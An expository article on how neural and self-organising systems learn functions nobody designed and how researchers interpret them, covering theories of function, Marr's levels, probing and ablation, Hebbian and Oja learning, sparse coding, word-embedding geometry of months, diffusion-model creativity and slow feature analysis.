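# How Functions That Nobody Designed Are Learned and Interpreted in Neural and Self-Organising Systems

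## What a learned function is and what interpreting one involves

A learned function is something a system computes or does through training, evolution or local adaptation, without anyone having written down how. The best-known systems with learned functions are artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. Others include electronic circuits produced by simulated evolution, grids of simple interacting cells and some adaptive materials. An engineered function, by contrast, follows a method that a designer wrote down before the system was built. Interpreting a learned function means working out afterwards what the system does and how.

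People design a neural network's training procedure, so they specify how the network learns but not what it learns. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models.

One common way to sort a list of numbers is to take them one at a time and move each leftwards past every larger number. We can see from this description why the method works on any list. After each move, the numbers handled so far are in order, so by the end the whole list is. A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories, such as photographs to "cat" or "dog". To make one, somebody collects labelled photographs, chooses a network with several million adjustable numbers, and runs a procedure that alters those numbers until the network classifies most of the photographs correctly. The result is a file of numbers, none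 of which is labelled as representing a feature such as ears or whiskers. Its makers can count its errors on photographs they held back from training. They can use this count to estimate how often the classifier works on similar photographs, but not to explain why it works or guarantee that it will work on other kinds.

In *Reverse engineering trained networks*, the Barak laboratory at the Technion compares this position to roughly understanding the laws of evolution without understanding the biology of a particular organism.

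### What people still specify

"Nobody designed it" is too loose as it stands, because people decide a good deal. How much depends on the process.

A neural network consists of artificial neurons. Each takes in some numbers, multiplies every one of them by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed rule:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the bias, and a the neuron's activation. A common choice of f leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a neuron with this f takes as inputs the brightness of six pixels, arranged in two columns of three, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Its weights are −1 for the left column and +1 for the right, and it has no bias. If the left column is black and the right one white, the activation is 3. If all six pixels are the same grey,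 it is 0. If the left column is white and the right one black, the sum is −3, which f turns into 0. The neuron detects vertical edges that are bright on the right. Training produces neurons like this without anyone designing them. Barez and colleagues describe how Zeiler and Fergus visualised what the image classifier AlexNet had learned in 2014 and found that its early layers detected edges, while deeper ones responded to increasingly complex patterns.

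A layer is a set of neurons that operate in parallel. The first layer takes the raw data as input, each later layer takes the activations of earlier ones, and the last layer produces the network's output.

Training starts from random weights. A cost, which is a single number, measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones, and gradient descent lowers it. For each weight the procedure calculates the slope of the cost C and takes a small step downhill:

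w ← w − η · ∂C/∂w

Suppose a model has a single weight w and its output is wx. The input x is 2, the desired output is 6, the weight starts at 1, and the loss is the squared error. The first output is 2, so the loss is 16. The slope of the loss is 2x(wx − 6) = −16, so a step of size η = 0.05 raises the weight to 1.8 and reduces the loss to 5.76. Further steps bring the weight close to 3. Real training adjusts millions or billions of weights together in the same way, over a great many examples.

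People choose the architecture (how many neurons there are and how they connect), the data, the loss function, the step size and when training stops. Training, rather than a designer, sets the final weights and therefore what each neuron responds to, which may be nothing that has a name.

Evolution copies members of a population with random changes (mutation), and the better performers leave more copies (selection). The process needs a score for each variant but not the gradient of that score. An experimenter who evolves an electronic circuit decides how a string of symbols encodes a circuit, how mutation may alter the string, and how to test and score the results. One such search produced a circuit that tells two tones apart. In nature, nobody makes these decisions. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares gradient descent to selection because random starting weights contain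 many patterns and training amplifies those that reduce the error, though it adds that the cost function strongly directs this selection. Gradient descent also usually changes a single network in calculated steps, whereas evolution makes random changes across a population.

In local adaptation, each part of a system adjusts itself by a rule that uses only the signals reaching that part. The classic example is Hebb's rule, which strengthens the connection between two neurons that are active together. No outside process has to compute a loss for the whole system, but people still choose the parts, the wiring, the local rule and the input signals. Local rules and gradient descent are both learning rules, which are procedures that change a system's adjustable parameters in response to data or error. Learning is the change these procedures produce.

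Local adaptation is one route to self-organisation, the growth of order from local interactions among parts, none of which contains a plan of the whole. The notion is notoriously vague, and Shalizi (1997), in *Self-Organization*, proposes a way to measure it. The complexity of a process is the amount of information an observer needs to predict its behaviour, and a process organises itself if its complexity rises over time while its input stays constant or purely random. A function can therefore be learned without being self-organised in any clear sense. A network that trains on photographs, for example, fails the condition on input because photographs are full of order, which may be the source of whatever order the network acquires. Shalizi counts learning among the cases where distinguishing self-organisation from organisation by something outside remains an unsolved problem.

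### Three senses of "function"

In mathematics, a function is a mapping that pairs each input with an output. Both the edge neuron and the whole cat-and-dog classifier have one. Researchers can establish a mapping by measurement, at least for the inputs they have tried. Biologists and engineers usually mean more than a mapping when they talk about what a part is for, and philosophers have offered two competing accounts of what else they mean.

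*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) defines a part's function as its role in an explanation of what the larger system can do. An assembly line can produce a car because each station can do a simpler task and the tasks follow a certain order, and a station's function is the task cited in this explanation. Similarly, the heart functions as a pump relative to an analysis of how the body moves food and oxygen around, because the heart can pump and the analysis explains that transport partly by citing the pumping. Somebody could also analyse the "circulatory noise" of mammals and call the heart a noise-maker, but Cummins thinks such an analysis is hardly worth giving. An analysis is more interesting when the parts' abilities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and when the parts' organisation explains more of what the whole can do, so how appropriate it is to talk of functions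 is a matter of degree.

On the rival account, a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. This account descends from a 1973 article by Larry Wright, which Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits with changing the direction of the whole debate. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, defends a historical version that she first set out in 1984. Roughly, an item has the function of doing something if it is a copy of earlier items that did it, and it exists because they did. Hearts have the function of pumping because ancestral hearts pumped and so helped to spread the genes for hearts. On this view, a defective can opener still has the function of opening cans, even if it will never open one. Cummins's account can't allow this, because it requires that a part be capable of performing its function. Clouds, however, do function as rain-makers in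 the water cycle in Cummins's sense, although they have no purpose.

An edge neuron in the first layer of the cat-and-dog classifier shows how these senses differ. Its mapping can be worked out by arithmetic, but the mapping alone doesn't determine what the neuron contributes. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. The activity of such a cell correlates with edges in the image, borders between objects and small elements of texture, so it could stand for any of them. Finding the neuron's role requires looking at how later neurons use its activation. It functions as a contour detector if they combine its activation with others to trace the outline of an ear, and as a texture detector if they use it to gauge the coarseness of fur. It may well do both. A separate question is which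 effect training selected the neuron for, such as whether its weights arose and persisted because responding to edges lowered the cost. The finished weights don't record this, so answering it requires saved copies of the network from earlier in training, or a fresh training run.

A neighbour in the same layer might have a weighted sum that is negative for every training photograph. Its activation is then always zero, so it has no role in sorting cats from dogs. Gradient descent doesn't change its weights either, because a tiny change in them makes no difference to the cost and every slope is zero. The neuron survives training because nothing removes it, not because of anything it does. It still has a mapping, though, and an odd photograph taken after training may push its sum above zero. The neuron will then influence the answer in a way that no training example shaped.

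It is debatable whether gradient descent can confer functions in the historical sense. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) holds that training is a form of artificial selection, and that the function of a configuration of weights is its role in reducing the training error. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws a similar parallel because natural selection and machine learning both determine which dispositions persist. The difficulty is that Millikan requires copying. Evolved circuits are literally copied, but a network under gradient descent has no offspring. One could reply that its weights after each step are a near-copy of its weights before. Millikan also allows an item to derive a function from the device that produced it, so a training procedure that people built to obtain classifiers would give the network as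 a whole the function of classifying. This seems to do much less to establish a function for any single neuron.

Millikan imagines a molecule-for-molecule double of a person that comes together by accident. On her account, the double's heart does not have the function of pumping, because it has the wrong history. Similarly, a file of weights that matched a trained network by chance would have the same mapping and the same roles but no selected effects. So inspecting a finished network cannot establish what its parts were selected for. Most interpretation researchers inspect finished networks, and their claims are about mappings and roles.

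### Marr's levels

In 1982 David Marr, who studied vision, proposed that an information-processing system needs describing at several levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to AI. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the steps it uses to turn inputs into outputs. The implementation level covers how those representations and steps are physically realised.

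Marr illustrated his levels with a cash register. Shoppers expect the same total whatever order the goods are rung up in, and expect to pay nothing if they buy nothing. The register computes addition because addition meets such expectations. The levels constrain one another only loosely. The register may use the algorithm taught in school, which writes numbers in base ten, adds from the right and carries, or it may solve the same problem by different steps in binary. Either algorithm can run on gears or transistors.

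An engineered system comes with all three descriptions because people had to produce them to build it. They decided that the register should add, chose the algorithm, and drew the circuit. The descriptions may contain mistakes or may since have been lost.

Knowledge of a trained network is uneven. Anyone who holds the weights can inspect the implementation in full, since a computer can print every weight and activation. (For an evolved circuit or an adaptive material, even the implementation may not be fully known, because physical effects that nobody listed can contribute to the result.) At the computational level, people know the training objective because they wrote it. Ku and colleagues show how much this objective can predict about a network's behaviour. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are first trained to predict the next piece of a text, so they should do better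 when the correct answer is a common string of words, even on tasks where commonness is irrelevant. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, showed this pattern. When it counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

The same result illustrates why the learned mapping shouldn't be inferred from the objective alone. Nobody set out to build a counter biased towards round numbers. An objective defines success on the training data, and many different mappings can succeed about equally well there.

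Nobody wrote the algorithm that a trained network uses. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, note that without interpretation Marr's scheme applies to such a network only trivially. One can call the lists of activations the representations and the whole run of calculations from input to output the algorithm, but this description fits every network, so it doesn't explain how any particular one works. Interpreting a learned function is largely a matter of working out its specific representations and algorithm.

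Because the levels are only loosely related, more than one algorithm may fit all the available measurements. Identifiability is the question of whether those measurements single out one explanation or leave several equally good ones. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a popular method of breaking a network's activity into meaningful features does not yield a unique breakdown.

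### Basic tools, and why presence is not use

A mechanism is the set of parts and interactions that produce a given behaviour, and researchers look for mechanisms by watching and by interfering.

The simplest way to observe a system is to run it on chosen inputs and record the activation of each part. In probing, the researcher then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from these activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations carry information about that property.

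In ablation, the researcher intervenes by switching off a part of the system or fixing it at a constant value, then measures what changes. Neuroscientists call this a lesion, and in electronics it is called clamping. In patching, the researcher runs the system on two inputs, copies a part's activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output shifts towards what the first input produced. Both methods measure the effect as the score on a normal run minus the score on a run with a replaced activation, usually averaged over many inputs. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the reasoning behind them. Changing a cause would change its effect, but changing the effect would not change the cause, so changing the parts of a suspected mechanism one at a time reveals what each contributes.

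Probing alone cannot show that a system uses the information it carries, because almost anything that depends on the input carries some information about it. Baker and colleagues distinguish carrying information from three further conditions, namely that the information is useful for the system's goals, that it is in a format later stages could read, and that they do read it. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, which is useful to an animal, but a simple readout could extract it only after much more processing. Conversely, the brain of a rat in a maze might hold the texture of the walls in a readable format even though the rat finds the cheese without using it. Hu and colleagues point out that researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise the object.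 They also note that language models can encode grammatical properties that their training task never required.

Part of the trouble is that the probe is itself a trained system. A powerful probe can compute a property that the network never computed, just as a second classifier could detect a cat from the raw pixels. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using simple probes and comparing the results with those of the same probe trained on random representations. They also describe a way to use the probe to intervene on the network. The researcher removes the direction that the probe relies on from the activations, lets the network continue, and checks whether its behaviour gets worse. If it does, that is evidence that the network uses the property, provided the intervention removed nothing else.

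If ablating a part does not harm behaviour, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Cummins gave a relevant example in 1975. A person's left kidney removes waste from the blood, even though a working right kidney could do this alone. An ablation that does harm behaviour can also mislead. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted singing immediately because it upset downstream circuits, while permanently destroying the region caused only temporary deficits. In artificial networks, later parts can partly compensate for an ablated one, to a degree that varies with the input. Ablation therefore measures the effect of losing a part together with the response of the rest of the system, and identifying the part's role takes more than one such measurement.

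An explanation should be judged by its faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the system does internally, not by how plausible it sounds. Researchers often test a proposed mechanism in two ways. Disabling the mechanism should destroy the behaviour, and disabling everything else should leave the behaviour intact. Barez and colleagues observe that it is hard to pass both tests strictly, because many behaviours depend on redundant pathways.

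Evidence about learned functions comes from mathematical theory about what learning rules extract from data, from case reports on evolved circuits and cellular automata, and from measurements on physical networks that learn by local rules. Some controlled experiments fully reverse-engineer small trained networks. Other studies compare learned solutions with engineered ones or test interpretation methods on systems whose workings are already known. Studies of large models survey their neurons and features, or try to trace their internal activity or translate it into words.

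## Theory: patterns that learning rules extract from data statistics

Researchers can sometimes predict what a system will learn before training it, using the learning rule and statistics of the data, such as how strongly two inputs vary together. They can then test the prediction by training the system. The simplest case is a single neuron that learns by a local rule.

### Hebb's rule and Oja's correction

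The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed his rule for nerve cells in 1949. For an artificial neuron whose output y is just the weighted sum of its inputs, the usual formula is:

Δw = ηyx

Under Hebb's rule, each weight changes in proportion to its input times the output. If the inputs average zero, the average change is ηCw, where C is the covariance matrix. The diagonal entries of C are the variances of the inputs, and the other entries measure how much each pair of inputs rises and falls together. An eigenvector of C is a direction that multiplication by C stretches without turning. The stretching factor, or eigenvalue, equals the variance of the data along that direction. The weights grow exponentially along every eigenvector, and fastest along the one with the greatest variance. They therefore come to point in that direction, but they also grow without limit.

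The Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja cured the growth in 1982 with one extra term:

Δw = ηy(x − yw)

For small steps, this is nearly the same as applying Hebb's rule and then rescaling the weights to length 1. The rule is still local, since the update to each weight uses only that weight's input and value and the neuron's output. The average change is now η(Cw − vw), where v is the variance of the output. Apart from the unstable case where every weight is zero, this change vanishes only if w is an eigenvector of C with length 1. If we split w into pieces along the eigenvectors, a piece with eigenvalue λ grows at a rate proportional to λ − v, so the piece with the largest eigenvalue always grows relative to the others. The weights settle on the direction of greatest variance, called the first principal component.

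Suppose two inputs have the covariance matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Each has a variance of 2, so there are 4 units of variance in total. The eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71), with variance 3, and (0.71, −0.71), with variance 1. Let the weights start at (1, 0) and let η be 0.1. Then Cw is (2, 1) and v is 2, so the average change is 0.1 × [(2, 1) − 2 × (1, 0)] = (0, 0.1), and the weights become (1, 0.1). The next step takes them to about (0.99, 0.20). They approach (0.71, 0.71), where Cw equals 3w and the extra term exactly cancels the growth. The neuron's single output now captures 3 of the 4 units of variance. (Other starting points can lead to (−0.71, −0.71), which is the same solution with the sign reversed.)

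The neuron learns what its two inputs have in common, although nobody designed it to do so. It does this by finding the direction of greatest variance, which may not be the most useful one. For example, recording the first input in millimetres instead of centimetres would multiply its variance by 100, and the neuron would then respond almost only to that input.

Gradient descent can similarly favour strong patterns. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2014 result by Saxe and colleagues on networks with several layers but no nonlinear rule f. They solved the training equations exactly for uncorrelated inputs and suitable starting weights, and found that these networks learn stronger correlations between inputs and outputs before weaker ones.

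### Self-organising maps

Oja's neuron reduces each input to one number. The self-organising map, which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in the same period, spreads the inputs over a grid instead. Each unit of the grid holds a list of numbers m, as long as an input and random at first. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take an input x and find the best-matching unit, the one whose list is closest to x.
2. Move that unit and its neighbours on the grid towards the input, by m ← m + ηh(x − m). The factor h is 1 for the best-matching unit and falls towards 0 with distance on the grid.
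3. Shrink the neighbourhood and the step size η a little, and take the next input.

Suppose a row of three units holds 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and the input is 1.0. The middle unit matches best. If η is 0.5 and h is 0.5 for the two neighbours, the units change to 0.4, 0.95 and 0.55. Because neighbours move together, nearby units come to hold similar values. The wide neighbourhood at the start puts the map into rough order, and the narrow one later lets each unit specialise.

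An analyst might train a map on countries described by income, birth rate and life expectancy, then place each country at its best-matching unit. Colouring the map by one variable at a time shows where countries with high incomes or long life expectancy lie. Shading each unit by how much its values differ from its neighbours' shows possible borders between groups. In *Neuroinformatics*, Gorban ranked the wide use of such maps second among the practical achievements of neural networks over the preceding decade, behind the extraction of explicit rules from data.

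The maps are easy to misread because distances on the grid do not match distances in the data. Two adjacent units may hold very different lists of numbers, since the map does not show gaps in the data as empty space. Crowded regions of the data get more units, so a large area on the map reflects many examples rather than great variety. Data that vary in more than two ways have to be folded to fit a flat grid, and a fold can put similar inputs far apart. The axes have no inherent meaning, and a new run with different random numbers may rotate the map or arrange it differently. It is sensible to trust a cluster only if it reappears across runs and also shows up in the distances between the original inputs.

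### Why image patches yield edge detectors

Principal components do not explain the edge detectors that appear in trained image networks. In photographs of natural scenes, the covariance of two pixels depends mostly on the distance between them and little on their position in the picture. The principal components, which are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, are therefore close to waves, which look like stripes running across the whole patch. Covariance only records how pairs of pixels vary together, so it misses the alignment of many pixels that forms an edge.

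Bruno Olshausen and David Field tried a different objective in 1996. Their model rebuilds each image patch I as a weighted sum of learned patterns φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and it pays a price for every pattern it uses:

E = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The first part is the reconstruction error, summed over pixels. The second is a sparsity penalty on the coefficients a, where S(a) may be |a| or log(1 + a²), and λ sets how much it counts. For each patch, the procedure finds the coefficients that make E smallest. It then adjusts the patterns:

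Δφᵢ = ηaᵢ(I − Σⱼ aⱼφⱼ)

With a single pattern, this rule has the same form as Oja's rule. Both multiply an output by the part of the input that the outputs fail to reconstruct. A separate step limits the size of the patterns because larger patterns would allow smaller coefficients and so avoid the penalty.

To see what the penalty does, compare one coefficient of 2 with four coefficients of 1. The squares add up to 4 in both cases, but the |a| penalty is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second. The cost therefore favours patterns that can describe a patch with a few large coefficients. Most natural patches are smooth apart from a contour or two. Building a short contour out of waves takes many of them, which must reinforce one another at the contour and cancel everywhere else. A pattern that already has the contour's position and angle can do the job almost alone. Contours occur in many places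 and at many angles, so the trained patterns come out localised and oriented, in a range of sizes. This reasoning makes the result intelligible, but Olshausen and Field got the patterns themselves from simulation, not from a formula. (Sparse autoencoders later applied the same trade-off to the activations of language models.)

Independent component analysis looks for filters whose outputs are statistically independent. This is a stricter condition than being uncorrelated, because two uncorrelated outputs may still tend to be large at the same moments. In 1997 Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski applied it to natural images and also obtained edge filters like those from sparse coding. With as many patterns as pixels and no noise, independent component analysis becomes a form of sparse coding, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

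The first layers of image classifiers are a more independent case. AlexNet learned edge detectors even though its training rewarded correct labels and had no term for sparse or independent activations. Brains have edge detectors too. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported in 1959 that cells in the cat visual cortex respond to bars and edges at particular positions and angles.

### From a match to a mechanism

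The resemblance between the learned detectors and cells in the visual cortex supports the idea that edges are a regularity of natural images that many different procedures will pick up. It does not favour sparse coding over rival explanations of the cortex, because they predict detectors of the same broad shape. Simon and colleagues mention edge detectors when discussing the hypothesis that the brain reduces redundancy in sensory input. They write that some of the hypothesis's predictions hold "suspiciously well" in deep learning, though they regard the extent of the likeness between artificial and biological networks as controversial. The cells may also not have learned edges from images. Some cells in newborn kittens respond more strongly to particular angles before the animals have seen anything, so evolution or spontaneous activity in the developing brain may have contributed.

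Researchers can distinguish these explanations by testing where their predictions differ. In sparse coding the patterns compete, so when one accounts for a contour, the coefficients of overlapping patterns fall, whereas in independent component analysis each output is a fixed weighted sum that does not depend on the other outputs. If labels produce the edge detectors in a classifier, training it on labels for which edges are useless should weaken those detectors. The detailed shapes of response regions can also help distinguish the explanations. Dario Ringach's recordings from macaque monkeys, published in 2002, included many blob-like regions that the early models did not reproduce.

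Gorban observes that networks with the same initial architecture, trained on the same data, often learn different decision rules. A theory may therefore predict a statistical pattern that all these networks share without predicting how any one of them uses it.

### Months and years from word counts

Waves are a poor description of edges, but they turn out to be a good description of the calendar. A word embedding represents each word by a list of numbers learned from which words occur near one another. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the shapes that months and years should form in these lists. They compare Pᵢⱼ, the frequency with which words i and j occur close together, with PᵢPⱼ, the frequency expected by chance:

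Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Common embedding methods approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of this matrix, much as Oja's neuron learns the leading eigenvector of a covariance matrix.

For months, M depends almost entirely on the interval between them. January goes with March about as much as June goes with August. Each row of the month table is then the row above it shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any table like that are waves. Four seasons are enough to show the consequence. Give each season a score of 2 with itself, 1 with its two neighbours and 0 with the opposite season:

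| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Winter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

One eigenvector has the same value for all four seasons, so it doesn't separate them. The next two are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). Using these as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). These four points lie on a circle in seasonal order. Twelve months form a circle in the same way.

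Years lie on a line with two ends, so their embeddings form an open curve. The tendency of two years to occur together falls off roughly exponentially with the gap between them. Under the theory, the components of the embeddings are therefore waves whose amplitude shrinks as their frequency rises. The first two components trace a smooth arc, and later ones add ripples to it. Since a sum of waves can approximate a straight line, a linear probe can read the year off the embedding, more accurately as it uses more components.

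Karkada and colleagues estimated the theory's free parameters from word counts, not from the embeddings it was meant to predict. They compared the predicted shapes with embeddings trained on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia and with the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The circle and the arc appeared in both. The theory correctly predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their overall scale. It assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but on Wikipedia about half are negative. Some deviations can be traced to the text. "May" sits off the circle because it is also a verb, and the years of the two world wars put kinks in the curve. When the prompt makes clear that May is a month, Gemma's later layers move it back towards its place on the circle.

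The researchers also tested the explanation by altering the data. They removed all the information about which months occur with which other months, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle. This showed that their theory, although it fitted the original embeddings, had located the cause too narrowly, because the circle did not require the counts from which they had first derived it. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski", for example, occurs more often with December than with August, and together such words indicate the time of year. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, while a set of number words was not.

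The proofs apply to word embeddings. For Gemma the evidence is only that the shapes agree, not that the model uses them.

### Predicting individual generated images

Some theory now predicts a network's individual outputs. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from pictures, and it generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. For a finite training set, the ideal way to remove noise is known exactly. It estimates the clean picture as an average of all the training images, weighted towards those closest to the current noisy picture. Moving towards one training image increases that image's weight, so the process ends in an exact copy of it. A diffusion model that did its training task perfectly could therefore never produce anything new, but real diffusion models do produce new images.

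Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, trace the novelty to two restrictions in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. Locality means that each output pixel depends only on a surrounding patch of the input, and equivariance means that the same rule applies at every position. They worked out the best possible noise remover under these restrictions. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding patch with every patch in the training images and moves the pixel towards the centres of the ones that match. Different parts of the picture can then follow different training images, producing a mosaic of patches.

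The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The ideal procedure can reproduce only those two. With patches of three by three pixels, the restricted procedure can produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of its patch. The number of such pictures grows exponentially with image size.

Kamb and Ganguli started their formula and trained networks of two common designs, ResNets and U-Nets, from the same noise and compared the resulting pictures pixel by pixel. The table gives the median r² over 100 pictures, where 1 is a perfect match. The "copying" columns show how well the ideal, memorising procedure does.

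| Training images | ResNet, theory | ResNet, copying | U-Net, theory | U-Net, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR10) | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The photographs are a better test than the clothing because copying already scores well on clothing. For the U-Net on faces, the 0.90 figure comes from a version of the theory without equivariance; the version with equivariance reaches 0.85. The theory also explains why these models draw trousers with three legs. In the last stages, each pixel depends on a patch only a few pixels wide, so one part of the picture develops a leg without any information about how many legs are elsewhere.

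Kamb and Ganguli's predictions depend partly on the trained network. The patch size in their formula shrinks as the noise is removed, and they have no way to calculate it, so they set it by comparing the formula with the network at each stage. The formula agrees less well with networks that contain attention layers, which let distant parts of an image affect one another. For one such network trained on CIFAR10, the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for copying.

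Other work supports the general idea. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) also finds that, over most of the noise range, averages over patches approximate trained networks better than the ideal procedure does. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the account to images made of discrete symbols, measuring closeness by the number of symbols that differ.

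The source of the locality is disputed. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 study by Lukoianov and colleagues that traces it to the data. They calculated the best linear noise remover, which depends only on the mean and covariance of the training images. It was local for natural images, where nearby pixels vary together, but not for aligned faces, where distant pixels do too. Trained networks showed the same sensitivities. When the researchers made invisible changes to the pixel statistics of the training set, the networks learned different sensitivities, which is stronger evidence for the data's role than the match alone. The linear formula also predicted outputs better than recent formulas built on the ideal procedure, and adding its locality to the patch theory gave the most accurate version so far.

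Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, argue that neither account is enough. They trained variants of a U-Net on the same 1,000 faces. The standard version produced new and fairly realistic faces. Adding a pooling layer, which widens the receptive field (the region each pixel depends on), made the network mostly copy its training images, and removing one produced distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels, the parallel filters in each layer, produced blurred faces. Since the data never changed, data statistics cannot be the whole explanation. A theory based on locality fits the pooling results quite well. The blurring is harder to explain by locality, because the network with fewer channels had the same receptive field as the standard one.

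The size of the training set may account for part of the disagreement. Simon and colleagues cite experiments in which U-Nets and attention-based transformers produced nearly identical pictures from the same noise. When data are plentiful, they may lead different architectures to the same result, but the choice of architecture may matter more with only 1,000 images.

### How far such theory reaches

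Simon and colleagues, including Kamb and Karkada, argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging and compare it to mechanics in physics. Much of their case rests on simplified systems that theorists can solve, such as networks that are linear in their inputs or in their weights. Real networks are linear in neither, and theorists have solved only special cases of them, with no unified framework. Large networks also follow simple empirical laws, such as a steady fall in error as data and computing power grow, but no theory can reliably predict how fast the error will fall. There is also no agreed mathematical definition of a feature.

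Simon and colleagues expect the theory to describe broad statistics of training and of what networks represent, and they leave the meaning of particular parts to interpretability research. Months and image patches can be analysed mathematically because their statistics have a symmetry that someone can write down. Nobody has found such a symmetry for most of what networks learn. Simon and colleagues point out that people turned to deep learning because it is very hard to write down a function that tells dogs from cats by their pixels.

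## Theory and experiment: patterns in time and the laws behind them

The order of frames in a film carries information that separate photographs lack, and a system can learn from it without anyone labelling the data. In a film of a dog walking, the brightness of most pixels changes from frame to frame, while the dog itself stays in view. *Linear Dimensionality Reduction* (2014), a survey, gives a reason to look for slow signals: pixels can change quickly, but the identity, pose or position of the object behind them changes much more slowly. A system can also learn by predicting the next moment of a recording and comparing the prediction with what happened.

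### Slow features and neighbours in time

Laurenz Wiskott and Terrence Sejnowski built a method on slowness in 2002. Slow feature analysis looks for a function g that turns many fast-changing inputs x(t) into one output, y(t) = g(x(t)), that changes as slowly as possible. *How slow is slow?* (2009) states the problem as minimising

Δ(y) = ⟨ẏ²⟩, with ⟨y⟩ = 0 and ⟨y²⟩ = 1

Here ẏ is the rate of change of y, and the angle brackets stand for an average over time. The two conditions fix the mean at 0 and the variance at 1. Without them the best output would be a constant, which carries no information about the input.

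Suppose a slow signal s and a fast signal f are sine waves with variance 1, and f oscillates ten times as fast. If Δ is 1 for s, it is 100 for f, because Δ squares the rate of change. The system receives x₁ = s + f and x₂ = f, but not s itself. Among weighted sums of these inputs that have variance 1, the slowest is x₁ − x₂, which equals s, so the method recovers the slow signal exactly. Oja's neuron, which maximises variance, would converge to about 0.85s + 1.38f, which is mostly the fast signal because f is present in both inputs.

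For weighted sums, the analyst rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1, computes the covariance matrix of the changes from one moment to the next, and takes the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. For nonlinear functions, a common approach is to add products such as x₁² and x₁x₂ as extra inputs and follow the same steps.

*Autoencoding Slow Representations for Semi-supervised Data Efficient Regression* (2020) cites Berkes and Wiskott's 2005 finding that nonlinear slow features share many characteristics with complex cells in the visual cortex. These cells respond to an edge at a particular angle even when the edge shifts a little. As with sparse coding, the resemblance does not establish that the cortex learns this way. The slowest signal is also not always the one an analyst wants. In a film shot at dusk, it may be the fading light. *How slow is slow?* reports that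 the method can detect signals slower than the force driving the data.

Slow feature analysis still minimises a number, but Vargas, Foong and Zhang (2023), in *Dynamical Equations with Bottom-Up Self-Organizing Properties Learn Accurate Dynamical Hierarchies*, describe a system that has no cost function. It gives each symbol in a sequence a random starting point in space. At every step, it pulls the points of recently active symbols towards their common centre, in the spirit of Hebb's rule, and pushes the other points away from that centre. It then rescales the whole map. Symbols that often occur close together in time end up close together in space, with small clusters forming first and later merging into larger ones. The researchers tested the system on sequences with nested groups of symbols, and it recovered the groups better than rival methods in seven of eight experiments. When they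 changed the groups partway through, the points rearranged themselves. However, the researchers did some of the optimising themselves by trying different strengths for the pulls and pushes and keeping those that gave the best results.

### Causal states

A predictor needs to retain only the information about the past that helps predict the future. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) formalises this idea using causal states. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future.

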